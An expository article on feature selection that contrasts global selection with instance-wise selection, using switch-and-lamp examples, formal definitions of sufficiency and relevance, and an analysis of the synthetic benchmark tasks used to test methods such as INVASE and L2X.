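# Instance-Wise Feature Selection: How It Differs from Global Selection and What a Correct Selection Must Satisfy

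## Features, relevance and selection for a whole dataset

Feature selection, in statistics and machine learning, is the task of finding which inputs an outcome depends on. A feature is one input variable, such as a column of a table, a pixel of an image or a word of a text. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) note in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* that gene-expression data can easily have more than 10,000 features, many of which may be unrelated to the disease under study. The classical form is global selection, which picks one subset of features for the whole dataset. Instance-wise selection, a newer form, picks a separate subset for each case.

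Global selection is much better understood than instance-wise selection. It has an exact definition and decades of theory about relevance. Under conditions that are easy to forget, it can also be tested simply, by predicting the outcome from the selected features alone and checking whether the predictions get worse.

### One small table

A staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and it is on when exactly one switch is up. Each row of a dataset records whether each switch is up, whether a window on the landing is open, and whether the lamp is on. Two more columns record whether the top switch is down and whether the window is shut. Only eight different rows can occur, all equally likely.

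| $X_1$: bottom switch up | $X_2$: top switch up | $X_3$: window open | $X_4$: top switch down | $X_5$: window shut | $Y$: lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The staircase is only an illustration. The numbers come from the "Correlated XOR" example in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994). That example shows most of what can go wrong in global selection.

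Each row is an instance, a single case described by the values of all its features. The last column holds the label, the outcome to account for. Capital letters stand for the variables ($X$ for all the features together, $Y$ for the label) and small letters for their values in a particular row. If $J$ is a set of column numbers, $X_J$ means the columns in $J$. A mask is the same set written as zeros and ones. For example, the mask 11000 keeps the two "switch up" columns and drops the rest.

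A predictor is a model that takes feature values and returns a probability for each possible label. A loss is a number that measures how far the prediction is from the true label, so lower is better. The 0-1 loss is 1 if the predictor's top label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. The log loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A predictor that always answers fifty-fifty on the lamp has a log loss of one bit per row, and one that always gives the true label probability 1 has a log loss of zero.

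The conditional distribution $p(y \mid x_J)$ is how often each label occurs among the instances that share the values $x_J$. In the table, the lamp is on in half of the rows where the bottom switch is up, so $p(Y=1 \mid X_1=1) = 1/2$. If we also know that the top switch is down, the lamp is certain to be on, so $p(Y=1 \mid X_1=1, X_2=0) = 1$.

This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't change the odds that the lamp is on, but knowing both positions determines whether it is. Two features can therefore matter together even when neither matters alone, and any procedure that inspects the columns one at a time will discard both switches along with the window.

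### What there is to explain, and in what form

The outcome in the last column may be an observed label, which makes the selection a claim about the world, or the output of a trained model, which makes it a claim about the model. *Towards Rigorous Interpretations* (Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue, 2021) defines selection to cover both cases. *Instance-wise Feature Grouping* (Masoomi, Wu and colleagues) criticizes people for confusing the two tasks, and moves from labels to outputs by replacing the true distribution $P(Y \mid X)$ with the model's own.

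That swap hardly changes the formulas, but it does change their meaning. Suppose a model has learned to compute the state of the lamp from $X_1$ and $X_4$ alone. The pairs $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_4\}$ are equally good answers for the labels. Both pairs also determine the model's output on the eight rows of the table, although the model does not use $X_2$. Showing that it does not use $X_2$ would require running the model on a row that never occurs, in which the top switch is both up and down.

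Answers also come in two forms, attribution scores and selections. An attribution score is a number measuring how far a feature, or a set of features, accounts for an outcome. A selection is a list of the features included. Afchar and colleagues treat scoring as a step towards selecting: they score the subsets, then use the scores to return a small one. They leave the scale of the scores to the application. A negative score makes sense in sentiment prediction, where a word can flip the meaning of a sentence, but it may not in a recommender system trained on clicks. In every application, they require the scores to separate features that contribute from features that don't, and they regard an attribution method that yields no correct selection as suspect. That seems right, because one can't tell from scores of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 on three columns whether the third column is needed.

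### Blanking out a feature

To test whether a feature matters, one removes it and sees what changes. A model that takes five numbers as input still needs all five, so something must replace the removed value. Three replacements are common: a fixed value (zero or the column's average), a random draw from the feature's own distribution, and a random draw from its distribution conditional on the remaining features.

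They can differ completely. For example, suppose a model computes the lamp's state from $X_1$ and $X_2$. When both switches are up, $X_4 = 0$ and the output is "off". Suppose we then blank out $X_2$ and keep the other four columns.

- With the fixed value zero, the model receives a bottom switch up and a top switch down, and its output flips to "on". The feature looks decisive. But in a row where the top switch was down already, putting a zero in place of a zero changes nothing, and the same feature looks idle. The difference comes entirely from somebody's decision to code "up" as 1.
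- With a draw from the column's own distribution, $X_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the output becomes a coin toss. Half of the draws produce a top switch that is neither up nor down.
- With a draw conditional on the kept columns, $X_4 = 0$ forces $X_2 = 1$. The output stays exactly as it was, and $X_2$ gets no credit, even though the model computes with it.

Filling in missing features with a fixed value or an independent draw can give the model inputs unlike anything in the data, and its behavior on those inputs may not matter to anyone. Afchar and colleagues blame such inputs for the weak results of SHAP, a popular scoring method, in the variant that fills the gaps with averages. A conditional draw produces only inputs that can occur, but it requires knowing or estimating the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones, for every subset under consideration. It also cannot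 distinguish between two features that carry the same information. The right way to fill the gaps depends on the question. Inputs that cannot occur can be exactly the ones needed to study the mechanism inside a model. The conditional draw is the natural choice for finding which information determines the outcome, and the definition of sufficiency below is similar, since it compares an instance only with other instances that can occur.

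Global selection avoids much of this trouble because the same columns are missing from every row, so one can delete them and train a new predictor on the rest. Afchar and colleagues set the ignored features to zero in their formal definition, but they point out that nobody can mistake these zeros for data, because the subset is known.

### The smallest subset that suffices everywhere

Their definition starts from what it means to be a function. A dataset is a set of pairs $(x, y)$. It is a function if no $x$ comes paired with two different labels. Now cover up all the columns outside $J$, so that rows which used to differ may look the same. The subset $J$ is sufficient at an instance $x$ if all the rows that now look like $x$ still have one label between them. The functionality domain $A_J$ is the set of instances where this holds:

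$$x \in A_J \iff \text{every } x' \text{ in the domain with } x'_J = x_J \text{ has the same label as } x.$$

Global selection, Problem 1 in the paper, is then to find a subset $J$ with as few features as possible such that $x \in A_J$ for every $x$. Afchar and colleagues note that this agrees with the definition in Blum and Langley's 1997 article on relevant features, and they add the instance-wise version.

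We can solve Problem 1 by hand for the staircase example. The empty set fails because the lamp is sometimes on and sometimes off. Each column alone fails because each of its values occurs with both labels. Of the ten pairs, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_4\}$ succeed in every row, and the other eight fail in every row. Problem 1 therefore has two solutions, each with two features. $X_4$ is a copy of $X_2$ with the signs reversed, so either can replace the other. Afchar and colleagues find such ties unproblematic and "rather natural" when features are correlated. The ties are harmless for predicting the lamp, but they will mislead a reader who takes one selection as the only list of features that matter.

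Ties of this kind can arise only when some combinations of values never occur. Suppose that every combination could occur, and that $J$ and $K$ are both sufficient everywhere. Any feature that is not in both lies outside $J$ or outside $K$, so changing it alone cannot change the label. Changing all such features, one after another, therefore leaves the label the same. This means the features common to $J$ and $K$ are sufficient by themselves, so there can be only one smallest subset. The argument does not apply to the staircase, because only 8 of the 32 conceivable rows exist.

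Real labels are often noisy, and then two identical rows may carry different labels. Under the strict definition no subset is sufficient at such a row, not even the full set of features. The usual repair is to require that the selected features fix the distribution of the label instead of the label itself:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x_J) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that can occur.}$$

In words, $Y$ is independent of the other features given $X_J$. Without noise this is the old condition again.

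Small subsets can have a worse problem, which John and colleagues illustrate with an early algorithm named FOCUS. It searched all subsets for the smallest one that determined the label on the training data, which is Problem 1 taken literally. Given medical records that include each patient's social security number, FOCUS returns only that number, because it identifies the patient and each patient has one diagnosis. The subset is sufficient, but no learning algorithm can use it to diagnose a new patient. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) adds that splitting the number into thirty binary digits would not help either, as long as it takes more than thirty other binary features to determine the diagnosis.

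### Strong relevance, weak relevance and the Markov blanket

Problem 1 evaluates whole subsets. John and colleagues built their XOR table to show how badly older definitions of relevance worked for single features. One definition counted a feature as relevant if its value shifts the probability of the label. In the staircase example, no feature meets this definition, not even the switches. Another counted a feature as relevant if its value shifts the joint probability of the label and all the other features. Every feature meets this one, even the window, because knowing that the window is shut rules out half of the rows. A third required the feature to appear in every logical formula for the label. Only the bottom switch meets that requirement, because a formula can use $X_4$ in place of $X_2$.

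Their way out was to have two grades. Write $s_i$ for the values of all the features other than $X_i$. The feature $X_i$ is strongly relevant if, for some combination of values that can occur,

$$p(y \mid x_i, s_i) \neq p(y \mid s_i),$$

so that losing $X_i$ loses something even when everything else is at hand. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but the same inequality holds with some smaller set of other features in place of $s_i$. It is irrelevant if neither is the case. On the staircase the bottom switch is strongly relevant, the two columns about the top switch are weakly relevant, and the two window columns are irrelevant, which is what anyone would want to say.

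Weak relevance is common in practice, even when no column is an exact copy of another. For example, programmers often encode a colour with four possible values as four columns in a neural network's input, one per colour, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0s in the rest. Any three of these columns determine the fourth, so none of them is strongly relevant, however much the colour matters.

A sufficient subset must contain every strongly relevant feature. If $J$ were sufficient without $X_i$, then $p(y \mid x)$ would depend only on $x_J$, which is part of $s_i$, the other features, so $X_i$ would add nothing to them. A smallest sufficient subset contains no irrelevant features, because removing one from $J$ would not change $p(y \mid x_J)$. The only choice in Problem 1 is therefore among the weakly relevant features, and the subset needs just enough of them to be sufficient.

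*Toward Optimal Feature Selection* (Koller and Sahami, 1996) states the same idea in terms of information. It proposes eliminating a feature whenever it gives little or no information beyond what the remaining features supply, which covers both irrelevant and redundant features. The rule is based on the Markov blanket, a term from the study of probabilistic networks. A Markov blanket of $Y$ is a set of variables that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting $Y$. A smallest Markov blanket therefore solves Problem 1 in its noisy form. On the staircase, the rule first discards the two window columns. It can then discard either $X_2$ or $X_4$, but not both, because removing one makes the other indispensable. A feature's relevance therefore depends on which other features remain. Koller and Sahami considered the exact method computationally intractable and offered an approximation.

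Practical methods fall into three families: filters, wrappers and embedded methods. Filters score each feature with a statistic computed from the data and keep those that score well, regardless of which predictor is used later. A typical filter requires a feature's mutual information with the label (the average number of bits by which the feature reduces uncertainty about the label) to exceed a threshold. Zaffalon and Hutter (2002), in *Robust Feature Selection by Mutual Information Distributions*, tried such filters on 1,101 e-mails containing 21,611 different words. A plain filter kept about 822 words on average. A stricter one, which kept a word only if its information was above the threshold with 95% probability, kept about 123 and predicted spam significantly better for a stretch of the data. Wrappers instead train the actual predictor on one subset after another and keep the subset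 with the best accuracy. The lasso, an embedded method, fits a linear model under a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. All of these methods have trouble with XOR. Each switch has zero mutual information with the lamp, so a one-at-a-time filter drops both; neither switch helps a linear model; and a greedy wrapper, which adds one feature at a time, stops because the first step brings no gain. In Kohavi and John's experiments with the decision-tree learner ID3, their greedy wrapper raised average accuracy on eight real datasets from 84.53% to 86.67%, but lowered it from 86.06% to 76.47% on six artificial ones, most of them built around interactions. On some of the artificial datasets, it selected no features. Masoomi and colleagues note that the lasso also tends to keep just one of several redundant features, which doesn't help a geneticist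 who wants to see all the genes that act together.

### Why prediction can certify a global selection

One can check whether a subset $J$ is sufficient for the whole dataset without knowing how it was selected. The argument is short and follows from a decomposition by Brown and colleagues.

Let $q(y \mid x_J)$ be any predictor that uses only the columns in $J$. Its average log loss is the expected value of $-\log q(Y \mid X_J)$. Multiply and divide inside the logarithm by the true distributions $p(Y \mid X_J)$ and $p(Y \mid X)$, and the loss splits into three parts:

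$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid X_J)] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{p(Y \mid X_J)}{q(Y \mid X_J)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{p(Y \mid X)}{p(Y \mid X_J)}\right] + \mathbb{E}[-\log p(Y \mid X)].$$

The first part is the predictor's own error. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $q$ equals the true distribution of the label given the selected features. The middle part is the conditional mutual information $I(X_{\text{rest}}; Y \mid X_J)$, the information about the label that the unselected features add to the selected ones. It is also never negative, and it is zero exactly when $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x_J)$ for every $x$ that can occur. The last part, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the noise that remains when one knows all the features, and it does not depend on $J$ or $q$.

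The best possible predictor that uses only $X_J$ reduces the first part to zero, which leaves a log loss of $H(Y \mid X) + I(X_{\text{rest}}; Y \mid X_J)$. The best predictor that uses all the features has a log loss of $H(Y \mid X)$. The two differ only by the middle part, $I(X_{\text{rest}}; Y \mid X_J)$. So the best achievable log loss from $X_J$ equals the best achievable from $X$ exactly when $Y$ is independent of the other features given $X_J$, which is the definition of sufficiency in every row that can occur. Brown and colleagues remark that Koller and Sahami had adopted this middle part as a sensible quantity to minimise.

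One step of the proof requires the selection to be global. The predictor sees the values $x_J$ and, in effect, the mask, because it can tell which columns are missing. A mask that is the same for every row carries no information about any particular row, so knowing it in addition to $x_J$ changes no probability. This step fails if the mask can differ from row to row.

In the staircase example, the best possible loss is 0 bits with the full table, and also with $\{X_1, X_2\}$ or $\{X_1, X_4\}$. With the bottom switch alone, it is 1 bit. Now suppose the lamp's state is recorded wrongly one time in ten. No predictor can then do better than about 0.47 bits. Either pair still reaches that figure, and the bottom switch alone still leaves 1 bit. The test works as well as before because it depends on whether dropping the other columns increases the best possible loss, not on how large that loss is.

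### Where the certificate runs out

People usually report accuracy rather than log loss, but accuracy is weaker evidence when labels are noisy. Suppose a single feature has two equally common values, and the label is "yes" 60% of the time when the value is 0 and 90% of the time when it is 1. The best guess is "yes" in both cases, so the best predictor is right 75% of the time with or without the feature. However, the feature lowers the best log loss from about 0.81 bits to 0.72, and it is strongly relevant by the formula of John and colleagues. Kohavi and John describe a strongly relevant feature as one whose removal makes the optimal classifier perform worse. If performance means accuracy, as it mostly does in their article, this example contradicts them. Accuracy is enough in one case, when a predictor using only $X_J$ is right on every instance that can occur, because $X_J$ then determines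 the label.

The theorem also concerns the *best achievable* loss, but in practice we measure the loss of a trained predictor. That loss includes the predictor's own error, which can hide a missing feature. A logistic regression (the standard linear model for yes-or-no labels) fitted to the staircase has a best loss of 1 bit with all five columns and 1 bit with none, so someone applying the test carelessly would accept the empty set. A trained predictor may also improve when features are removed. Kohavi and John report that C4.5, a decision-tree program, had an error rate of 24.3% on a benchmark with three relevant and three irrelevant features, and 11.1% with only the relevant ones. They also give a case in which dropping strongly relevant features helps. The label is true when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both true or $X_3$ is true, and the learner can express only simple conjunctions. Its best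 rule is "$X_3$", which is right in 87.5% of cases, and adding either of the other features makes it worse.

The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the weaker of the two predictors, which is often the one that has all the features. A low loss from $X_J$ shows that $X_J$ allows a loss at least that low, but it shows that nothing is missing only if one also knows the lowest loss achievable from all the features. That lowest loss is zero when the labels are noise-free, but with noisy labels one has to trust that the full predictor is close to optimal. This is easier when explaining a model instead of labels, because one can run the model on any row and read off the distribution exactly.

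Zaffalon and Hutter stress that an estimate of mutual information from a sample comes with no indication of its reliability, so a small gap in loss may be real or due to chance. If the same held-out data were also used to choose $J$ from many candidates, the result will make $J$ look better than it is. Kohavi and John's wrapper chooses features this way, so they measure its final accuracy on separate data. Some researchers had reported accuracy from the inner loop, which Kohavi and John call a subtle way of training on the test set.

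Even a perfect comparison establishes only that $J$ is sufficient. The full set of features always passes, and so does $\{X_1, X_2, X_3\}$, although it includes the window, which is unnecessary. One can then remove features one at a time until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency, but the resulting subset need not be the smallest. Suppose the staircase data had a sixth column, a four-valued code for the positions of both switches. Elimination may well discard the code first, because it adds nothing to the switches, and end at $\{X_1, X_2\}$. Neither switch can then be removed, even though the code alone would be sufficient. Ruling out a smaller sufficient subset generally requires searching the smaller subsets, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features. One of the datasets in Kohavi and John's experiments, on DNA, has 180 features and hence about $1.5 \times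 10^{54}$ subsets. For data of that size, one can realistically claim only that a selection is sufficient and that no single feature can be removed from it.

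## Selecting features for one instance

On the staircase, selecting features separately for each row gains nothing, because every row needs the same two features. Many outcomes depend on different features in different rows. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a hypothetical café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. A global selection has to include the temperature and the sales of all four drinks, but three of these five features are enough on a cold day and four are enough on a warm day.

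Machine-learning researchers studied the problem mainly to explain single predictions of complex models. *Learning to Explain* (2018), by Chen, Song and colleagues, treated instance-wise selection as a form of model interpretation. Its method, L2X, selects a fixed number of features, set in advance, for every instance. *INVASE* (2019), by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, lets the number vary between instances. Afchar and colleagues thought that the instance-wise setting still lacked a formal definition, and provided one.

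### From a table to a function

Their definition again uses the functionality domain $A_I$, the set of instances where the subset $I$ is sufficient. To compute it, they treat the dataset as a binary relation, the set-theory term for any set of pairs $(x, y)$. Take a second lamp with two switches in series, so that it is on only when both are up. This is the logical AND, and its relation has four pairs:

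$$D = \{((0,0),0),\; ((0,1),0),\; ((1,0),0),\; ((1,1),1)\}.$$

Projecting the relation onto $I$ means setting the features outside $I$ to zero. For $I = \{1\}$ the result is

$$D_{\{1\}} = \{((0,0),0),\; ((1,0),0),\; ((1,0),1)\}.$$

The first two pairs of $D$ have merged into one, which causes no conflict because they had the same label. The last two now have the same input but different labels, so $D_{\{1\}}$ is not a function. It becomes one if we restrict it to inputs with the first switch down. The domain $A_{\{1\}}$ consists of the original instances with the first switch down, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

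Global selection looks for one subset whose domain covers every instance. Instance-wise selection, Problem 2 in the paper, fixes the instance first and then looks for the smallest subset whose domain contains it:

$$I^*(x) \in \arg\min_{J} |J| \quad \text{subject to } x \in A_J.$$

With two features, there are four domains to compute. $A_\emptyset$ is empty because the lamp is sometimes on and sometimes off. $A_{\{1\}}$ contains $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $A_{\{2\}}$ contains $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and $A_{\{1,2\}}$ contains every instance.

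| Instance $(x_1, x_2)$ | Lamp | Sufficient subsets | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | off | {1}, {2}, {1,2} | {1} or {2} |
| (0,1) | off | {1}, {1,2} | {1} |
| (1,0) | off | {2}, {1,2} | {2} |
| (1,1) | on | {1,2} | {1,2} |

The lamp is on only when both switches are up, so one switch being down is enough to keep it off. Afchar and colleagues work through the same example in their supplement, but the layout they describe there swaps the entries for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$.

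The ties on the staircase arose only because some combinations of values never occur. With the two switches, all four combinations occur, and the tie at $(0,0)$ exists because either switch's value is enough to keep the lamp off. An instance-wise selection of only the first switch is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the second switch had nothing to do with the lamp being off.

The definition refers to all the instances that can occur, and a sample is a poor substitute for them. If 10,000 rows contain measurements with many decimal places, no value repeats within a column, so each column by itself determines the label in every row, even if the column is pure noise. This is the same problem as with the social security number, but now every column has it. Afchar and colleagues avoid it by using synthetic data whose distribution they know completely.

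Afchar and colleagues also relate their definition to functional dependencies, in which some columns of a table determine another. Database theory has long studied these, but it looks for dependencies that hold throughout the table. As far as Afchar and colleagues know, nobody in that field had looked for dependencies that hold for a single row.

### Why a decomposition of variance gives a different answer

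Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is a standard statistical method for dividing a function among its inputs. It writes the function as a constant plus one term for each feature and each combination of features. To make the terms unique, it requires each term to average to zero over each of its variables. For AND, with the four input pairs equally likely, the terms are as follows.

| Instance | Constant | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_{12}$ | Sum |
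|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |

This describes the whole function accurately. The variance of the output is 3/16, and each of the three varying terms contributes 1/16, so both switches matter and they also interact.

This decomposition fails as a guide to single instances because each term has the same size at every instance, so no rule based on size can select one feature at $(0,1)$ and two at $(1,1)$. The sizes stay the same because the terms must average to zero. When the first switch is down, the second makes no difference to the lamp, yet $f_2$ still moves from −1/4 to +1/4 when the second switch goes up, and $f_{12}$ has to move the other way to cancel it. The signs vary between instances, but the sign of $f_1$ depends only on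 whether the first switch is up, which we already know.

Averages work better without the centring. The average output given $x_1 = 0$ is 0, and the output is never negative, so it must be 0 whenever $x_1 = 0$. The average given $x_2 = 1$ is 1/2, so the second switch alone does not determine the output in that case.

Afchar and colleagues concede that their definition loses some information that ANOVA keeps. If two features vary continuously and independently, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ each need both features at practically every point, so the selections are the same. ANOVA distinguishes the two functions because only the product has an interaction term. Afchar and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

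### How the separate answers add up

The union of the answers for all instances is sufficient at every instance. It contains a subset that is sufficient there, and the extra features cannot change that, because revealing more values can only remove rows that match $x$, and those rows already agreed on the label. For the café, the union of the cold-day and warm-day answers is the global list of five.

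However, the union need not be the smallest global selection. In the earlier example, a colour with four possible values is stored in four columns of zeros and ones. If the label is the colour itself, the red column is enough for a red item, and no other single column is. The same holds for the other colours, so the union contains all four columns. But any three columns determine the colour, so a global selection needs only three. For a red item, the other three columns are all zero, and together they are also sufficient, though none of them can be removed. This subset has three features instead of one, so it does not solve Problem 2, but a global selection can use it.

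If each instance has only one sufficient subset from which nothing can be removed, the union of these subsets is the smallest global answer. If a set $J$ is sufficient at every instance, then at any one instance we can remove features from $J$ for as long as the rest stays sufficient. The remaining features must be that instance's only such subset, so $J$ contains it. This holds at every instance, so $J$ contains the union.

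If every combination of values can occur, the union is also the smallest global answer, with or without ties. If feature $i$ belongs to a smallest answer at $x$, that answer is not sufficient without $i$, so some instance $z$ agrees with $x$ on the rest of the answer but has a different label. Replacing $z_i$ with $x_i$ gives an instance that agrees with $x$ on the whole answer and so has the same label as $x$. Changing feature $i$ alone has changed the label, so every globally sufficient subset must contain $i$. This is why the global answer for AND is $\{1,2\}$, however one breaks the tie at $(0,0)$.

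### Counting features in the standard test tasks

To test whether a method returns the right features, researchers need data for which they know what those features are. Yoon and colleagues tested INVASE on six synthetic tasks, Syn1 to Syn6, which later work has reused. Each instance consists of 11 independent draws from the standard normal distribution. A formula turns these draws into a number $U$, and the label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^U)$. The formulas below follow the version of Ellinson and colleagues.

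| Task | $U$ | Features needed globally | Features needed per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | $X_1 X_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Syn2 | $X_3^2 + X_4^2 + X_5^2 + X_6^2 - 4$ | 4 | 4 |
| Syn3 | $-10\sin(0.2X_7) + \lvert X_8\rvert + X_9 + e^{-X_{10}} - 2.4$ | 4 | 4 |
| Syn4 | as Syn1 if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise as Syn2 | 7 | 3 or 5 |
| Syn5 | as Syn1 if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise as Syn3 | 7 | 3 or 5 |
| Syn6 | as Syn2 if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise as Syn3 | 9 | 5 |

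The first three tasks are global problems, since the same features matter in every instance. In Syn4, $X_{11}$ determines which other features matter, like the temperature in the café. When $X_{11}$ is negative, the label's probability depends on three features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_{11}$. Otherwise it depends on five, $X_3$ to $X_6$ and $X_{11}$. Each case has probability one half, so an average of four features matter per instance, while seven matter across the dataset.

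These counts show how many unnecessary features a global selection includes. Returning the correct seven features for every instance of Syn4 would miss nothing, but four of them would be unnecessary in half the instances and two in the other half, an average of 43% of the features listed. A method that must return exactly five features for every instance does better but still cannot be right for all of them. In half the instances, at least two of its five features are unnecessary, which is at least 20% of the features it returns overall.

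L2X selects the same number of features for every instance, and the tasks in *Learning to Explain* do not expose this restriction. In its "Switch" task, as *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) describes it, the tenth of ten features is drawn from one of two normal distributions, centred on 3 and −3. The choice of distribution determines whether the task uses a formula in features 1 to 4 or one in features 5 to 8, and feature 9 is never used. Every instance therefore needs five features, the tenth and the four in the formula. Syn6 also needs five for every instance. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) lists Syn6 among the tasks in which the number of relevant features differs between samples, but only their identity changes. Testing whether a method can find the right number of features requires Syn4 or Syn5, where that number varies.

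The same task name can also refer to different tasks. *ProtoGate* (2023) uses the names Syn1 to Syn3 for adapted versions with unbalanced classes, and in all three, feature 11 determines which formula applies. Its Syn1 uses $x_1x_2 - x_3$ in one branch and $x_3^2 + x_4^2 + x_5^2 + x_6^2 - 4$ in the other, so an instance needs four or five features, counting feature 11. A score on that task does not measure performance on the Syn1 in the table.

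### Two definitions that look like one

In all these tasks, the label is binary and random, with a probability that depends on the features. No subset of the features determines the label, so a selection can at most determine its probability. The literature contains two easily confused versions of the requirement that it do so.

The target of INVASE, in the notation of Ellinson and colleagues, is the smallest $S$ such that

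$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x).$$

Afchar and colleagues instead treat the probability as the outcome. They apply Problem 2 to the function $f(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, so they require

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that can occur with } x'_S = x_S.$$

Each such $x'$ is called a completion of $x_S$. $p(y \mid x_S)$ is the average of $p(y \mid x')$ over the completions, weighted by how often they occur. INVASE's target requires this average to match $p(y \mid x)$, while Afchar and colleagues require $p(y \mid x')$ to match it for every completion.

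An example with two independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, is enough to distinguish instance-wise from global selection. Let $P(Y=1)$ be 0.1 at $(0,0)$, 0.5 at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and 0.9 at $(1,1)$. The average of $P(Y=1)$ over all four inputs is 0.5.

| Instance | $P(Y=1 \mid x)$ | Smallest $S$ whose average matches | Smallest $S$ whose completions all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.1 | {1,2} | {1,2} |
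| (0,1) | 0.5 | none needed | {1,2} |
| (1,0) | 0.5 | none needed | {1,2} |
| (1,1) | 0.9 | {1,2} | {1,2} |

At $(0,1)$ the true probability is 0.5, which is also the probability when neither bit is known, so selecting nothing meets INVASE's target. But the completions of the empty selection have probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Fixing the first bit at 0 leaves 0.1 and 0.5, fixing the second at 1 leaves 0.5 and 0.9, and only fixing both leaves a single value.

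The second definition is better for explanation. The first is defensible if the purpose is to give somebody the right probability with as little information as possible, since at $(0,1)$ they need none, but the empty selection is a poor *reason* for that probability. If a patient has one trait that lowers the risk of a disease and another that raises it, and the two cancel out, the risk is average and the first definition selects neither trait. Under the first definition, a sufficient selection can also stop being sufficient when we add information. Someone who knows neither bit at $(0,1)$ has the correct probability of 0.5, but moves to 0.3 on learning that the first bit is 0. Under the second definition, a sufficient subset stays sufficient whatever we add to it, and the argument about unions depended on that.

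Some methods compare a model's output at $x$ with an average output and credit the features for the difference. Afchar and colleagues also point out that the output at $x$ may happen to equal the average even though the outputs at other instances that share the same values do not.

The difference between the two definitions is easy to overlook because it disappears in three familiar settings. When labels have no noise, every probability is 0 or 1, and an average of such numbers can equal 0 or 1 only if they all equal that same value. In global selection, the equality $p(y \mid x_J) = p(y \mid x)$ must hold at every $x$, so all instances that share $x_J$ have the same probability. In the Syn tasks, the features are continuous, so the average equals the value at $x$ by coincidence with probability zero.

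Near-coincidences are common, however. In Syn1 the overall probability of label 1 is one half, by symmetry. In about 22% of instances, $X_1X_2$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which puts the true probability within 0.025 of one half. Selecting no features for such an instance adds less than 0.002 bits to the expected log loss, yet the task's answer key lists $X_1$ and $X_2$. This matters because methods do not enforce the equality exactly. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes how INVASE trains a selector and a predictor, with a third model as a baseline. Ellinson and colleagues write the corresponding objective as a prediction loss plus a penalty for each selected feature. Under such an objective, even a small penalty can give the empty selection a lower total loss than selecting $X_1$ and $X_2$.

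### Sufficient reasons

Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic arrived at almost the same definition as Afchar and colleagues. A sufficient reason for a prediction $f(x)$ is a set of features $S$ whose values in $x$ guarantee that output, whatever values the other features take. Some authors call this an abductive explanation. If no feature can be removed from $S without losing that guarantee, some call it a prime implicant, a term borrowed from Boolean logic. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares sufficient reasons for single instances with those for whole models.

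A sufficient reason must fix the model's output for every combination of zeros and ones in the other features, including combinations that never occur in the data. It is therefore equivalent to a subset with $x \in A_S$ only when the domain is complete. For the model that computes the staircase lamp from $X_1$ and $X_2$, $\{X_1, X_4\}$ is sufficient among the eight rows that can occur. It is not a sufficient reason, because on the complete domain $X_2$ can change while $X_4$, its reversed copy, stays the same. Sufficient reasons thus show which inputs the model computes with, which the eight rows could not. However, they may need more features, because the output must also hold for combinations that never occur.

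Bassan and colleagues call a feature necessary at $x$ if every sufficient reason for $f(x)$ contains it. They prove that a feature is necessary at $x$ exactly when changing it alone can change the output. For the two switches in series, both are necessary at $(1,1)$ and only the first at $(0,1)$. Neither is necessary at $(0,0)$, although the selection must include one of them. On a complete domain, there is only one globally sufficient subset from which nothing can be removed, and it contains exactly the features that are necessary at some instance. These are also the features that John and colleagues call strongly relevant.

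A single instance can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a lamp is on when most of its 21 switches are up, and all of them are up. Any 11 switches are enough to guarantee that the lamp is on, and no 10 are, so this instance has 352,716 minimal sufficient reasons. Global selection picks all 21 switches. Bassan and colleagues show that in the worst case the number of minimal sufficient reasons for one instance grows in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

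Removing features one at a time, as in global selection, can also select features for one instance. For the whole model, on a complete domain, this procedure reaches the same subset in any order, and that subset is the smallest. For one instance, the order determines which subset remains, and that subset may be larger than necessary. Suppose a lamp is on if switch A is up or if switches B and C are both up. In an instance where all three are up, removing A first leaves B and C, while removing B first leaves only A.

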